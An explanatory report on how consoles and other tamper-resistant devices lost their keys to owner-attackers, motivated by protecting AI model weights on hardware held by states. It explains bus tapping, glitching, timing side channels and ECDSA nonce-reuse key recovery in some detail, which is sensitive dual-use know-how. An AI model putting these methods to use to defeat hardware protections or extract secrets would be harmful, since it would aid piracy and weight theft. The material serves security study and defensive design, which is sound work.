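# The track record of tamper-resistant hardware against owners with physical possession

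## What must tamper-resistant hardware do when its owner is the attacker?

Tamper-resistant hardware is electronic equipment built to keep secrets from the people who hold it. The secrets are mostly cryptographic keys, and the equipment includes bank cards, phone SIMs, games consoles and the sealed modules in which banks process PINs. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, traces tamper resistance back to weighted naval codebooks, which a crew could throw overboard before capture, and to mechanical cipher machines that wiped their key settings when anyone opened the case. A newer proposal is to protect the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system, on machines held by a state that wants a copy. Such machines have almost no track record, but consoles, pay-TV cards, disc players and phones have a long one because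 their makers sold millions of them to people with a reason to break them.

A hypothetical film player contains a processor chip, a flash memory chip that stores its software, a working-memory chip and a disc drive. The films come on encrypted discs, and the player has to decrypt them to show them, so the key must be somewhere inside it. The owner has the player at home but is not supposed to have the key. Encryption normally protects a message between two parties from a third. Here the recipient and the eavesdropper are the same person, which no cipher can fix, so the key's protection depends on how physically difficult it is to extract.

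Ordinary computer security assumes that the machine's owner is the person to protect. In a 2019 talk on the Xbox, summarised in 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, Tony Chen of Microsoft contrasted PCs, whose designers defend the owner against outsiders, with consoles, whose designers must treat the owner as the threat and every exposed pin as under attack. From here on, an owner-attacker is a person or body that lawfully or physically holds a device and tries to extract its secrets.

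The risk from physical access depends on supervision. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance — a Cautionary Note*, pointed out that a service engineer could defeat a typical bank security module by disabling the alarm on one visit and taking the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules in supervised computer rooms. Nobody supervises the buyer of a film player, who can also buy several more and destroy them while learning how to defeat the protection.

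### What goes into the box

The maker needs to keep control of the keys and of which programs the processor runs. It uses digital signatures to control the programs. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The maker signs the player's software at the factory and puts only the public key in the player, so controlling which programs run needs no secret in the player.

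When the owner switches the player on, the processor first runs its boot ROM, code that the factory fixed in silicon and nobody can update. The boot ROM reads the next program from flash and starts it only if its signature is valid. That program checks the next one in the same way, and this boot chain continues up to the software that shows films. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, so it is part of the player's root of trust, on which every other security check relies. A mistake in the boot ROM stays in every player already sold. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the same arrangement in a real product. The boot ROM holds Apple's public key and verifies a boot loader, which then verifies the operating system's kernel.

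Signatures do nothing for secrecy, since anyone can read a signed file. For that the maker encrypts the software and the films, and now the player does need a secret key. The two protections lean on each other. If the processor can read the key, then whoever takes control of the processor can read it too. Many designs therefore put keys in a secure element, a small separate chip or an isolated part of a larger one, which uses the keys on request but never hands them over. (Data-centre processors offer a relative of this, the trusted execution environment, which isolates a program and encrypts its memory against the machine's operator.)

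Tamper-resistant hardware also uses one-time fuses, tiny links on the chip that change state once and can't be changed back without physically altering the chip. According to *SoK: A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), fuses in the Xbox 360 shut off the processor's debugging port, stored a key unique to each console and blocked a return to older software. Blocking older software matters because it has a genuine signature but still contains every bug the maker has since fixed.

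The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it. Apple's chips have both a unique ID that differs in each device and a group ID common to every processor in a class. A thief who extracts the key from our film player has opened only that player if the key is unique, but every player if they all share it. Anderson compares pay-TV cards with bank cards. Pay-TV cards often held one universal secret, so a single compromise let pirates make counterfeits in quantity, while a broken bank card exposes one account. Makers still use shared keys because they are convenient. A studio presses identical discs and a broadcaster sends everybody the same signal, so all the players or receivers must at some point arrive at the same key.

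Tamper resistance makes physical extraction or alteration difficult, but not necessarily impossible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reserves the word "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker can defeat within their budget. Tamper evidence leaves visible traces of an intrusion. It is close to worthless on a film player, because the owner who breaks the seal is also the only person who will inspect it. Tamper response makes the device detect an intrusion and erase its own secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this erasure zeroization.

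Responding to tampering is risky in consumer goods because a false alarm destroys a customer's product. Even mild alarms cause trouble. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard processors with a detector for abnormally slow clock signals, which an attacker can use to step through a program. Ordinary card readers produced such erratic clock signals at power-up that the card's operating system stopped using the detector.

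### The ladder of attacks

Attacks on the film player differ mainly in how close they come to the silicon. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the method laboratories use to rate attacks for certificates under the EU's cybersecurity scheme, sorts tools into three bands by purchase price: up to €10,000, €10,000 to €200,000, and above €200,000. The table roughly fits the player's attackers to those bands, and its prices cover equipment but not labour.

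| Attack | What it works on | Typical tools | Price of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Flaws in programs the player accepts | A computer | Lowest band |
| Board-level | Signals between chips | Soldering iron, debugging adapter | Mostly lowest band |
| Side channel | Timing, power use, radiation, memory traffic | Oscilloscope, power-analysis kit | Middle band for laboratory kit, less for a basic set-up |
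| Fault injection | Voltage, clock, reset line, light | Glitching equipment, lasers | Lowest band for electrical glitching |
| Invasive | The circuit itself | Probing station, electron microscope, ion beam | Middle band for probing, highest for the rest |

In a software attack, the owner gives the player a malformed file to exploit a bug in the program that reads it. In a board-level attack, the owner reads or alters the signals on the wires between chips, which is enough to get the key if the player ever sends it over those wires unencrypted.

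Side channels such as power consumption can let an attacker guess a secret in far fewer tries. *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (Skorobogatov, 2014) describes a microcontroller with an eight-byte password, which has 256⁸ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The chip compared the password one byte at a time, and its power consumption looked different when a byte was right. An attacker could therefore find each byte separately in at most 256 tries, and the whole password in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries, which took under ten minutes.

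Fault injection, or glitching, briefly disturbs the chip to cause an error that helps the attacker, such as skipping the instruction that rejects a bad signature. It can also greatly reduce the number of guesses needed to find a key. Some chips never output a stored key and only confirm whether a submitted value matches it. Finding a 128-bit key this way should take about 2¹²⁷ guesses. By disturbing the power supply during the comparison, Skorobogatov could test the key sixteen bits at a time, which cut the search to eight hours, and then to two minutes with a refinement.

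Invasive attacks open the package and probe or edit the circuit. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smartcard chip with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy, but working on the exposed circuit can be expensive. A focused ion beam workstation, which cuts and lays microscopic wires, cost several million dollars in 1996, though even then people rented time on one, and Anderson puts the later rental price at about $100 an hour. Skilled labour is harder to find than equipment. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) reports that Christopher Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon security chip, of the kind that computers use to guard keys, took six months and $200,000. Some attacks are more invasive than glitching but only remove the packaging and leave the circuit intact. In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson induced faults in chosen transistors this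 way, using a photographer's flashgun on a microscope.

IBM proposed the usual classification of attackers in 1991. Class 1 attackers are clever outsiders who lack inside knowledge and good equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class 2 are knowledgeable insiders with specialist training and sophisticated tools. Class 3 are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and design new attacks with the best instruments available. Anderson thinks the scheme is a bit dated, since Class 1 attackers now rent Class 3 equipment and Class 3 includes commercial rivals and university groups as well as national laboratories. The scheme for AI chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reflects this change by treating well-resourced non-state groups as capable of side-channel and voltage-glitch attacks with commercially available tools.

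The protection a chip provides changes over time, so any estimate of it applies to a particular year. In 2007 Anderson estimated that attacking a good single-chip product would take a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019 he judged that attackers were catching up, because security chips had mostly stayed at feature sizes of around 100 nanometres while chip-testing equipment kept improving.

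### Why designers draw the line at the chip's edge

Harrison and colleagues argue that the film player's designer should put the security boundary at the edge of the chip. The features an attacker must manipulate on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip. A board has tens to thousands of components, while a chip may have over a billion transistors, and the attacker has to work out which of them matter. So the designer should treat the inside of the processor as safe and everything outside it as hostile. No key leaves the chip in readable form, and the chip checks whatever comes in. An attacker with a soldering iron then finds only encrypted traffic, and has to attack the chip itself or give up. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and found that sound design of this kind and careful implementation could have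 prevented most of them.

Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that side-channel and glitch attacks come from outside the chip and cost roughly as much as board-level attacks, yet reach secrets inside it. A processor cannot authenticate its power supply or reset line with a signature. They therefore count these attacks as using further signals that an attacker can watch or manipulate, and leave the designer to reduce the threat, for instance by repeating critical checks at random intervals and changing keys often. That classification seems right, but it means the security boundary holds only as well as the chip withstands such attacks.

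The chip's edge is also an economic boundary. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than ten games, or about $600, and physically attacking the chip costs well over that. This target assumes an attacker who wants to save money on games, which does not describe a state. For highly critical systems with state adversaries, Harrison and colleagues say that attacks on the chip itself become realistic and that the designer needs defences at both the board and chip levels. They would still secure the board first, because forcing the attacker to go into the chip can only make the attack harder. Whether the cost of attacking the chip is high enough to deter a state depends on what the secret is worth.

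### What counts as a break

Cost per attacker can also mislead when many owners can use one attacker's work. If a break of the film player costs $200,000 and yields something that 100,000 other owners can use, it costs $2 per owner. A class break works on every device of the same design once it is found. Class breaks are the reason to keep two measurements separate. Time to first public break is the interval from a device's first sale to the first public demonstration that its main protection has failed. Repeat cost is the time, money and skill needed to break one more device once the method is known.

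ENISA's rating method makes the same division. It scores "identification", the work of finding and demonstrating an attack, separately from "exploitation", in which a different attacker follows the finished instructions on another specimen. More than a month's work scores five points in identification and eight in exploitation. If the discovery exposes a master key common to all the devices, exploitation generally scores nothing, because the instructions already contain the key. A case like Anderson's smartcard example falls between these extremes. Commercial laboratories in China charged about 30 cents a gate to reconstruct a circuit, so a typical card of 100,000 gates cost $30,000 to reconstruct. This had to be done only once, and after that the attacker only had to extract the memory of each further card.

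After a break, the maker can restore security by revoking keys, updating software or replacing hardware, which is called renewal. The faster the maker can do this, the less an attack is worth. ENISA gives the example of a card with individual keys, which the operator deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If a card holds system-wide keys, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. But renewal can't reverse what an attacker has already gained. The maker of the film player can stop a stolen key from unlocking next year's films, but can do nothing about films already copied.

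A single device can be broken several times, so any comparison of how long devices resisted attack has to specify which protection failed and on which hardware. Harrison and colleagues describe several breaks of the Xbox 360. Altered disc drives let it play pirated games but not run the owner's own programs. A software bug did allow that until Microsoft fixed it, and a timing side channel then let owners reinstall the vulnerable version. Later, a glitch on the reset line bypassed the signature check, until the final hardware revision stopped that as well.

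The date a break becomes public is the latest that the secret can have been lost, and a well-equipped laboratory may have had it much earlier. Anderson and Kuhn had it on good authority that at least one American chipmaker reverse engineered the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device with a classified algorithm, shortly after its launch, but the attacks that publicly discredited Clipper were on its protocol. A long period without a public break doesn't prove strength either. Smartcards looked secure for years while they were mainly used to identify mobile phones. Anderson's explanation is that nobody capable of attacking them had a motive, since a subscriber who hacked his own SIM would gain only the ability to charge calls to his own account.

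## How did the Xbox, PlayStation and Switch lose their secrets?

Microsoft subsidised the original Xbox and made its profit on games, so it wanted to block copied games, unlicensed programs and Linux, a free operating system that would have turned the console into a cheap PC. It relied on a single security system to block all three. Pirates, hobbyist programmers and Linux developers therefore all attacked the same system and could use each other's results.

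### The Xbox: a key on an open wire

Microsoft launched the Xbox in North America on 15 November 2001. The console's hardware was similar to a PC's. Its Intel processor was an off-the-shelf part, so Microsoft had to put its boot ROM in a neighbouring support chip. The 512-byte ROM held a decryption key, the same in every Xbox, and the code to decrypt and check the next program in flash memory. Whenever the console started, the ROM's contents crossed the circuit board to the processor unencrypted. Microsoft's engineers thought the connection was too fast for anyone to tap.

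Andrew Huang's *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002) describes how he tapped it. Huang, who had just finished a doctorate at MIT, first copied the flash memory. It contained what looked like start-up code, but that code's decryption routine turned the rest of the flash into noise. He then overwrote the code and the Xbox started anyway, so the real boot code had to be somewhere else. (Huang took the false code for a clever decoy. Linux developers later concluded that it was an obsolete draft, which Microsoft's build tools had left there by accident.)

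Huang looked for the key on the link from the support chip, which had only ten signals and a public specification. Reading the boot ROM directly would have meant stripping six or seven layers of metal off the chip and using an electron microscope. Eavesdropping on the working memory would have meant connecting to 128 data lines, and the key might never have gone there. A commercial analyser for the support chip's type of link cost over $25,000, but Huang designed his own tap in three weeks of spare time for about $50 a board. He recorded the traffic with a programmable chip he already had from his thesis work, then tried each run of 16 bytes in the recording as the key until the decrypted output stopped looking random.

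His memo is dated 26 May 2002. According to Reuters' *MIT Grad Student Hacks Into Xbox Security System* (2002), it came out on the weekend before 3 June, about six and a half months after the Xbox launched.

Anyone with the key could now decrypt the second program in the boot chain. They could also alter it, because the boot ROM's integrity check detected almost no changes. The boot ROM decrypted the program with a cipher called RC4 and compared the last four bytes with a fixed value. This works if every byte affects the decryption of the bytes after it, but RC4 treats each byte separately. If an attacker changes byte 1,000 of a 20,000-byte program, only byte 1,000 comes out different, and the last four bytes still match. The obsolete draft in the flash memory used a cipher in which each byte did affect the later ones, so whoever replaced that cipher with RC4 apparently didn't realise that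 the check depended on this property.

Companies soon sold modchips, small add-on circuits that made the console run altered software. Early ones needed 31 soldered wires, later ones needed nine, and some needed no soldering. An expert had spent three weeks finding the key, but repeating the attack now took only a cheap part and a few minutes' work.

Microsoft threw away thousands of support chips and had new ones made with a different key and an additional integrity check. The boot ROM had only a few bytes to spare, so Microsoft chose the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA) and used it as a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Every TEA key has three other keys that encrypt identically. This matters little in a cipher, but in a hash the file's contents take the place of the key, so an attacker can flip certain pairs of bits together without changing the fingerprint, and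 the altered file passes the check. A well-known cryptography textbook had warned against using TEA this way. The Xbox Linux Project used the weakness to redirect a single jump instruction to its own code.

The group extracted the new boot ROM within two weeks of the repaired consoles' first appearance. It used a compatibility feature that PC processors had kept since the 1980s to make the processor start from flash memory and read out the secret code. Another flaw made the key unnecessary. When the integrity check failed, the boot ROM was supposed to halt the processor by running past the highest memory address. The AMD processors in Microsoft's early development machines stop there, but the Intel processor in the finished console continues from address zero, where an attacker could leave an instruction. Microsoft released its repair before this flaw came to light, and judged another round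 of new chips too expensive.

Microsoft also failed to restore the Xbox's security through software updates. Xbox games ran with full control of the machine, so a bug in how a game read its saved files let owners take over the console. They could then install corrupted font files that exploited a bug in the main menu program whenever the console started. Microsoft fixed the menu program and blacklisted the old versions. But many game discs contained an update program with the same bug, and blacklisting that program would have stopped those games from working.

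Huang recommended checking the software with public-key signatures instead, but doubted that the code would fit in the 512-byte boot ROM. A larger ROM would have made every console more expensive to build, which is probably why Microsoft didn't use one, but the saving seems small compared with the cost of the discarded chips.

### The PlayStation 3: a key that was never in the console

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in Japan on 11 November 2006 and had no public break for more than three years. Its design was much stronger than the Xbox's. A hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, controlled which memory each program could use, and one of the processor's cores could isolate itself from the rest of the chip to handle keys. Sony also let owners install Linux, so some of the people who had broken the Xbox already had most of what they wanted. However, the hypervisor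 blocked Linux's access to the graphics chip, which gave some owners a reason to attack it. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the design and how much from a lack of motive.

In January 2010, George Hotz announced that he had got past the PlayStation 3's hypervisor, and he published his fault injection attack a few days later. His program, running under Linux, requested access to a block of memory from the hypervisor and then gave the block back. While the hypervisor was deleting the records that granted this access, Hotz disturbed the memory connection with an electrical pulse lasting about 40 billionths of a second, so that some deletions never reached memory. The hypervisor then treated the block as free, but Linux could still write to it. Hotz got the hypervisor to store its own memory-access tables in that block and edited them to gain access to all of the console's main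 memory. The attack did not give him access to the keys in the sealed core.

Sony removed Linux support with a software update on 1 April 2010, citing security. Owners who refused the update lost online play and could not run newer games. The removal blocked Hotz's method and gave Linux users a grievance. In August a USB device went on sale that exploited a software bug to run copied games. On 29 December 2010, just over four years after the console's launch, the hacking group fail0verflow explained at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Berlin, how to calculate the private keys with which Sony signed its software.

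Sony used a signature scheme called ECDSA. To sign a file, the signer computes a number z from its contents and picks a fresh random number k. A public formula turns k into another number, r. The signature consists of r and a second number, s:

s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, and division means multiplying by whatever number undoes the multiplication. An outsider with one signature has one equation and two unknowns, k and d, so d stays secret. Sony's software used the same k every time. Two signatures then share the same r, which makes the mistake easy to spot, and they give two equations:

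s1·k = z1 + r·d
s2·k = z2 + r·d

Subtracting the second from the first removes d:

k = (z1 − z2) / (s1 − s2) (mod n)

Putting k back into the first equation gives the private key:

d = (s1·k − z1) / r (mod n)

Suppose n is 19, and the maker signs two files whose numbers are z1 = 12 and z2 = 4. Both signatures have r = 9, with s1 = 15 and s2 = 2. An attacker computes k = (12 − 4)/(15 − 2) = 8/13. Dividing by 13 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. So k = 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 5. Then d = (15 × 5 − 12)/9 = 63/9 = 7, which is the maker's private key, and the attacker can now sign any file. In a real system n has about fifty digits or more, but a computer can still do the calculation in a fraction of a second.

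The group fail0verflow first had to use other flaws to decrypt the signed files. But the private keys were never in any PlayStation 3, so tamper resistance in the console could not have protected them. The mistake was in Sony's signing software. It led to a severe class break, because the consoles treated forged software as genuine. Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in January 2011, after Hotz had published a further key. In March it began signing new software with new keys, but this did not protect consoles whose owners refused the update.

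### The Switch: a bug in silicon

Nintendo launched the Switch on 3 March 2017. Its processor was Nvidia's Tegra X1, which Nvidia also sold for other products. Some of Nintendo's updates burn one of the chip's one-time fuses to block older software.

The chip's boot ROM has a recovery mode for loading programs over USB during manufacture and repair. It runs only signed programs, but it has to process USB messages before it has any signature to check. One kind of message stated its own length, and the boot ROM copied that much data without checking whether it would fit. An overlong message therefore spilled into neighbouring memory, including the part that told the processor which code to run next. Kate Temkin of the ReSwitched group and fail0verflow both published the flaw on 23 April 2018, just under fourteen months after the launch. (Other researchers had shown attacks on the Switch's operating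 system the previous December, but Nintendo could fix those with updates.)

An owner needed only a computer, a cable and a cheap part for entering recovery mode. The attack took effect before the console checked its fuses, so the protection against old software didn't help. Nintendo had shipped nearly 18 million consoles by then and couldn't repair any of them, because small corrections to the Tegra X1's boot ROM could be written to fuses only before the chip left the factory. Corrected consoles appeared in mid-2018, and a revised chip followed in 2019.

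In 2020 a group called Team Xecuter started selling modchips for these newer consoles. The chips injected faults into the processor's supply voltage while the boot ROM checked the first signature, and retried until the check went wrong. American prosecutors charged three people over the business that October, and one of them, Gary Bowser, later received a 40-month prison sentence. The arrests hurt the sellers, but by 2023 hobbyists had reproduced the method with a microcontroller that cost a few dollars. The factory correction had still made the attack harder to repeat on each console, since an owner now had to open it and do very fine soldering.

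The Switch 2 has held up better so far. Nintendo launched it on 5 June 2025, and a developer called pepsipu released a software-only jailbreak, a program that gets around the maker's restrictions, on 22 October 2026. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, reports that it works through SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool from Nintendo's online shop, and does not fully compromise the console. It cannot run copied games, though pepsipu used it to add new characters to *Mario Kart World*. Gaming Reinvented's *ns2jb Switch 2 Jailbreak Released* (2026) adds that it disappears at every restart and copies saved games only in encrypted form. Sixteen months was not a record, because attackers compromised the first Switch's boot ROM sooner after its launch.

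Owners have since extracted game files from several titles, according to Ubergizmo's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Progress Exposes Early Titles* (2026). Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reports that Nintendo appears to have withdrawn SmileBASIC from sale and that an update had apparently closed the hole by 10 November. None of these reports describes control of the boot ROM, so the Switch 2's main protection still seems intact. The result may matter less than the help pepsipu had from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Harper (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*. If such agents do more of the bug-hunting, the time it took to break past consoles will overstate how long a similar design would last today.

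### The PlayStation 4 and 5: software first, then the boot ROM

Sony launched the PlayStation 4 on 15 November 2013, and in December 2015 fail0verflow showed it running Linux. This break and later ones exploited software bugs, usually one in the web browser or another application and then one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sony fixed each bug in an update, so owners who wanted a jailbreak looked for consoles with old software.

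The group also attacked the PlayStation 4's system controller, a separate chip with its own memory. The chip manufacturer's documentation describes a simple form of tamper response, an option that erases this memory if someone fails to authenticate at the debugging port. fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 2* reports that the chip's built-in code reads the setting but never erases anything.

The PlayStation 5 followed on 12 November 2020 with a stronger hypervisor, which stops an attacker from even reading the kernel's code. A year later fail0verflow said it had the console's root keys and could decrypt its system software (The Verge Today, 2021), but the group did not publish the keys. The first public kernel attack came in October 2022. In October 2024 a hacker called Shuffle2 presented attacks on two auxiliary chips, one controlling power and clocks and the other handling storage. Both chips had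 ordinary buffer overflows, according to *Beyond Oberon* (2024), meaning that they accepted more data than they had room for.

On 31 December 2025 people began circulating what they said were the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), a blog post that much of the press coverage relied on, calls the keys validated because other developers vouched for them and the social network X took down a post containing them. The takedown is weak evidence, since X might remove such a post whether or not the keys worked. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* says only that the keys had "allegedly" leaked, and notes that Sony had made no statement.

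Neither account explains how anyone obtained the keys, but the timing suggests a possible link to an earlier talk, given at the Chaos Communication Congress on 27 December. In it, a researcher called tihmstar discussed AMD's security processor, the part of the PlayStation 5's chip that starts the boot chain. Tihmstar had practised on cheap desktop boards that AMD sells with chips whose graphics are faulty. The abstract, CCC's *Opening pAMDora's box* (2025), reports at least six bugs that no update can fix, and states that not every finding applies to the console.

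King of Computer Media's *German security researchers have successfully bypassed the PS5's security mechanisms* (2026) says that one of his techniques could extract protected keys from the chip's cryptographic unit. It also says that he ran his own code on a retail PlayStation 5 and reached his goal of playing custom songs in a music game, but the talk's abstract says he hadn't done so yet. He may have finished between the abstract and the talk, or the article may be wrong. A plausible method was therefore public four days before the leak, but there is no evidence that the leaked keys came from it. They could equally have come from someone who had held them since 2021.

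If the keys are genuine, they let people decrypt the boot loader, the first program to run after the boot ROM, and search it for bugs. Sony can't change the keys in consoles it has already sold. Spare keys in the chip would probably not have helped much, because an attacker who can extract one key can usually extract the rest.

The CyberSec Guru's further claim that anyone with the keys can sign their own boot loader is very doubtful. If Sony signs the boot loader the way it signed PlayStation 3 software, the private key isn't in the console for anyone to extract. One console hacker also objected that the leaked material is incomplete without further secrets held in the chip's fuses. The leak therefore looks like a serious loss of secrecy that leaves the signature check in place. An attacker would still need a bug in the boot ROM or in a later program.

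The PlayStation 5 breaks of 2026 exploited such bugs in later programs. In spring Andy Nguyen, a security engineer, released a tool for running Linux on the console. Tom's Hardware's *PS5 Linux loader goes public, turning 'Phat' consoles into full Linux PCs* says the tool used a hypervisor flaw Sony had already fixed. It worked only on consoles with old system software, versions 3 and 4. Hackaday's *Running Linux On The PS5 With A Hypervisor Exploit* (2026) reported that versions 6 and later were still firmly locked on 1 May.

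By the end of September, however, a jailbreak called Relapse reportedly worked in less than a minute on almost every PS5 firmware version except 14.00, which was then about two weeks old. According to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026), most consoles in shops had vulnerable software, and users were already running pirated copies of a game released on 15 September. In mid-October, Matteo (2026), in *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif*, reported a new hypervisor attack on version 13.60.

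Antipov (2026), in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*, reported on 20 October that Sony's next update had lasted less than three weeks, although hackers could not yet extract protected game files from it. The evidence for this last break was weaker, consisting of a video of what Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, calls an apparent kernel exploit. The next day Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, reported another update. Sony can still renew the console's security with updates, but only on machines whose owners install them.

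## How did the reset glitch defeat the Xbox 360?

Microsoft launched the Xbox 360 in North America on 22 November 2005, having corrected most of the first Xbox's mistakes. Owners could still play copied games almost at once. Within a year, hackers were using a software bug to run their own programs on the console. They demonstrated this publicly thirteen months after launch, and Microsoft soon fixed the bug. In August 2011, a hobbyist called GliGli published an attack that Microsoft could not fix on consoles it had already sold. GliGli's device sent the processor a very short electrical pulse during a security check, which made the check pass when it should have failed.

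### Why a short pulse makes a processor go wrong

A processor works in steps, and a regular electrical signal called the clock sets the pace. During each step, signals pass through chains of tiny switches. At the next tick, storage cells called registers capture the results. If the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and the slowest chain needs 8, every result arrives with at least 2 nanoseconds to spare.

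Voltage and clock glitches take away this margin. The switches work more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief dip in the supply might stretch the slowest chain from 8 nanoseconds to 11, and the register captures an old or half-finished value. An extra clock tick after 5 nanoseconds has the same effect, because the register captures its value before the chain has finished. After the glitch, the processor carries on normally with the wrong value. If the value was data, a calculation comes out wrong. If it was part of an instruction, the processor executes a different instruction, and if that instruction does nothing useful, the program has effectively skipped a step.

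The reset line normally returns the whole processor to its starting state, but this takes time. Harrison and colleagues explain that a reset glitch uses a pulse too short to finish the reset it starts, so the processor keeps running. Some of its registers may then hold zero instead of the proper value.

The pulse is easy to produce but hard to time. A 1 GHz processor goes through a billion clock cycles a second, and the attacker may need to hit a particular few of them. At any other moment the pulse does nothing or crashes the machine. Giller (2015), in *Implementing Practical Electrical Glitching Attacks*, met this problem even on a small 16 MHz microcontroller, where a cycle lasts 62.5 nanoseconds. Giller used extra clock pulses of 60 to 80 nanoseconds to break the chip out of a very long loop. A delay calculated exactly from the program's instructions failed, but trying a range of delays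 turned up one that worked, which was shorter than expected.

Attackers therefore look for a signal they can detect from outside shortly before the target, such as a status light or a message, and count from there. They slow the chip down if they can. They also prefer targets near the start of the boot chain, because after a failure they can restart the device and try again within seconds.

Glitches usually target a comparison followed by a branch, an instruction that sends the program one way or another. To check a program, the processor computes its hash, compares it with the expected hash, and then either starts the program or stops. Nobody knows how to make a malicious program with the right hash, and a fault while the processor is computing the hash almost certainly produces another wrong one. But a fault during the comparison or branch can make the processor accept the wrong hash, however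 strong the cryptography. Pay-TV pirates glitched smartcards this way before GliGli's attack, and researchers have since glitched the Xbox One and server processors.

### What Microsoft had improved

IBM custom-built the Xbox 360's processor for Microsoft with the boot ROM inside it, so someone like Huang no longer had an exposed wire to tap. The ROM was 32 kilobytes instead of 512 bytes, which left room for a proper signature check. The processor also had 64 kilobytes of internal memory, where it could decrypt and check the next program without sending anything across the board.

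That next program is a loader called CB, which Microsoft encrypts and signs. CB checks the hash of another loader, called CD, against one stored in CB itself, and then starts CD. CD loads the kernel and the hypervisor. The hypervisor checks the signatures of all later programs and makes sure no area of memory is both writable and executable, so an attacker who can write data into memory can't simply run it as a program.

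The console's main memory sits on chips separate from the processor, so the processor encrypts part of what it stores there, with keys that change every time the console starts. It encrypts the hypervisor's memory and keeps hashes of it to detect any alteration. It also encrypts the code of other programs, but keeps no hashes of that code because the processor chip lacks room for them. Ordinary data is neither encrypted nor hashed, since the graphics chip has to read it too.

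The Xbox 360's processor has 768 one-time fuses that hold the console's unique key and block older software by counting updates.

### The disc drive

The drive was an easier target than the processor. The processor can check that the data on a disc carries Microsoft's signature, but a perfect copy carries the same signature. Only the drive can tell whether the disc is an original, and Microsoft bought its drives from several manufacturers. According to *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012), hackers discovered almost immediately that they could replace the drive's software and play copies.

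Each drive shared a secret key with its console's processor so that nobody could simply swap in another drive. But one early model stored this key unencrypted in a separate memory chip and accepted any software without checking it. Harrison and colleagues describe other flaws in later models. Several had a maintenance mode, left over from manufacture, that let hackers replace the software. One sent out its key if it regained power with the tray half open, and its successor did the same over a different connector. Microsoft eventually used a wire inside the chip package to block any rewriting, but hackers drilled into the package and cut it. Companies sold kits that helped beginners place the drill.

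The processor still checked signatures, so these attacks directly allowed only copied games. But they made possible the next attack, which relied on an altered copy of a game.

### The King Kong bug

Programs request services from the hypervisor by number. In the kernel version Microsoft released on 31 October 2006, the valid numbers ran from 0 to 96, and the hypervisor was supposed to reject anything higher. The number arrived in a 64-bit register, but the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits before using all 64 to look up the service in a table.

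The check covers only the lower half of the number, so 3 × 2³² + 70 passes as 70, but the upper half changes the address at which the hypervisor looks for its table. On the Xbox 360, the upper part of an address also determines whether the processor applies encryption and hashing. An attacker could therefore make the hypervisor read its table from unprotected memory and place an entry there that led to their own code. Microsoft had not signed a graphics program in the game *King Kong*, so hackers altered it to make the graphics chip write the entry to memory.

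An update on 31 October 2006 introduced the one serious flaw in a hypervisor that had gone unbroken for eleven months. Hackers had a working attack by 16 November and showed it in public on 30 December, according to *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007). Microsoft fixed the flaw on 9 January 2007, ten weeks after introducing it and six days after receiving the details. Hackers then concentrated on getting the two hypervisor versions that had the flaw to run again.

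### Guessing a hash one byte at a time

The fuses prevented owners of updated consoles from going back to a faulty version. Every Xbox 360 kept the original 2005 kernel in its flash memory and applied updates on top of it. The loader compared the number of burned fuses with a number stored alongside the kernel. An owner who changed the stored number could start the old kernel on an updated console and then install one of the faulty versions. But a 16-byte hash protected the stored number, and calculating the right hash required the console's unique key.

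A 16-byte hash has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. Free60's *Timing Attack* (2007), a guide from a project for running Linux on the console, gives a time of about two seconds per guess, so trying them all would take around 2 × 10³¹ years. But the loader compared the hashes byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so it took about 2,200 microseconds longer to report failure when the first byte was right.

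The attacker could therefore find each byte separately by trying up to 256 values and keeping the one that took longer, as in the password attack on Skorobogatov's microcontroller. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, and about half that on average. At two seconds each, 2,048 guesses take 68 minutes, and Free60 reports that a typical run took about an hour and ten minutes.

Once the faulty kernel was running, the owner could read the console's unique key and then switch freely between kernel versions. Microsoft replaced the comparison routine in newly built consoles.

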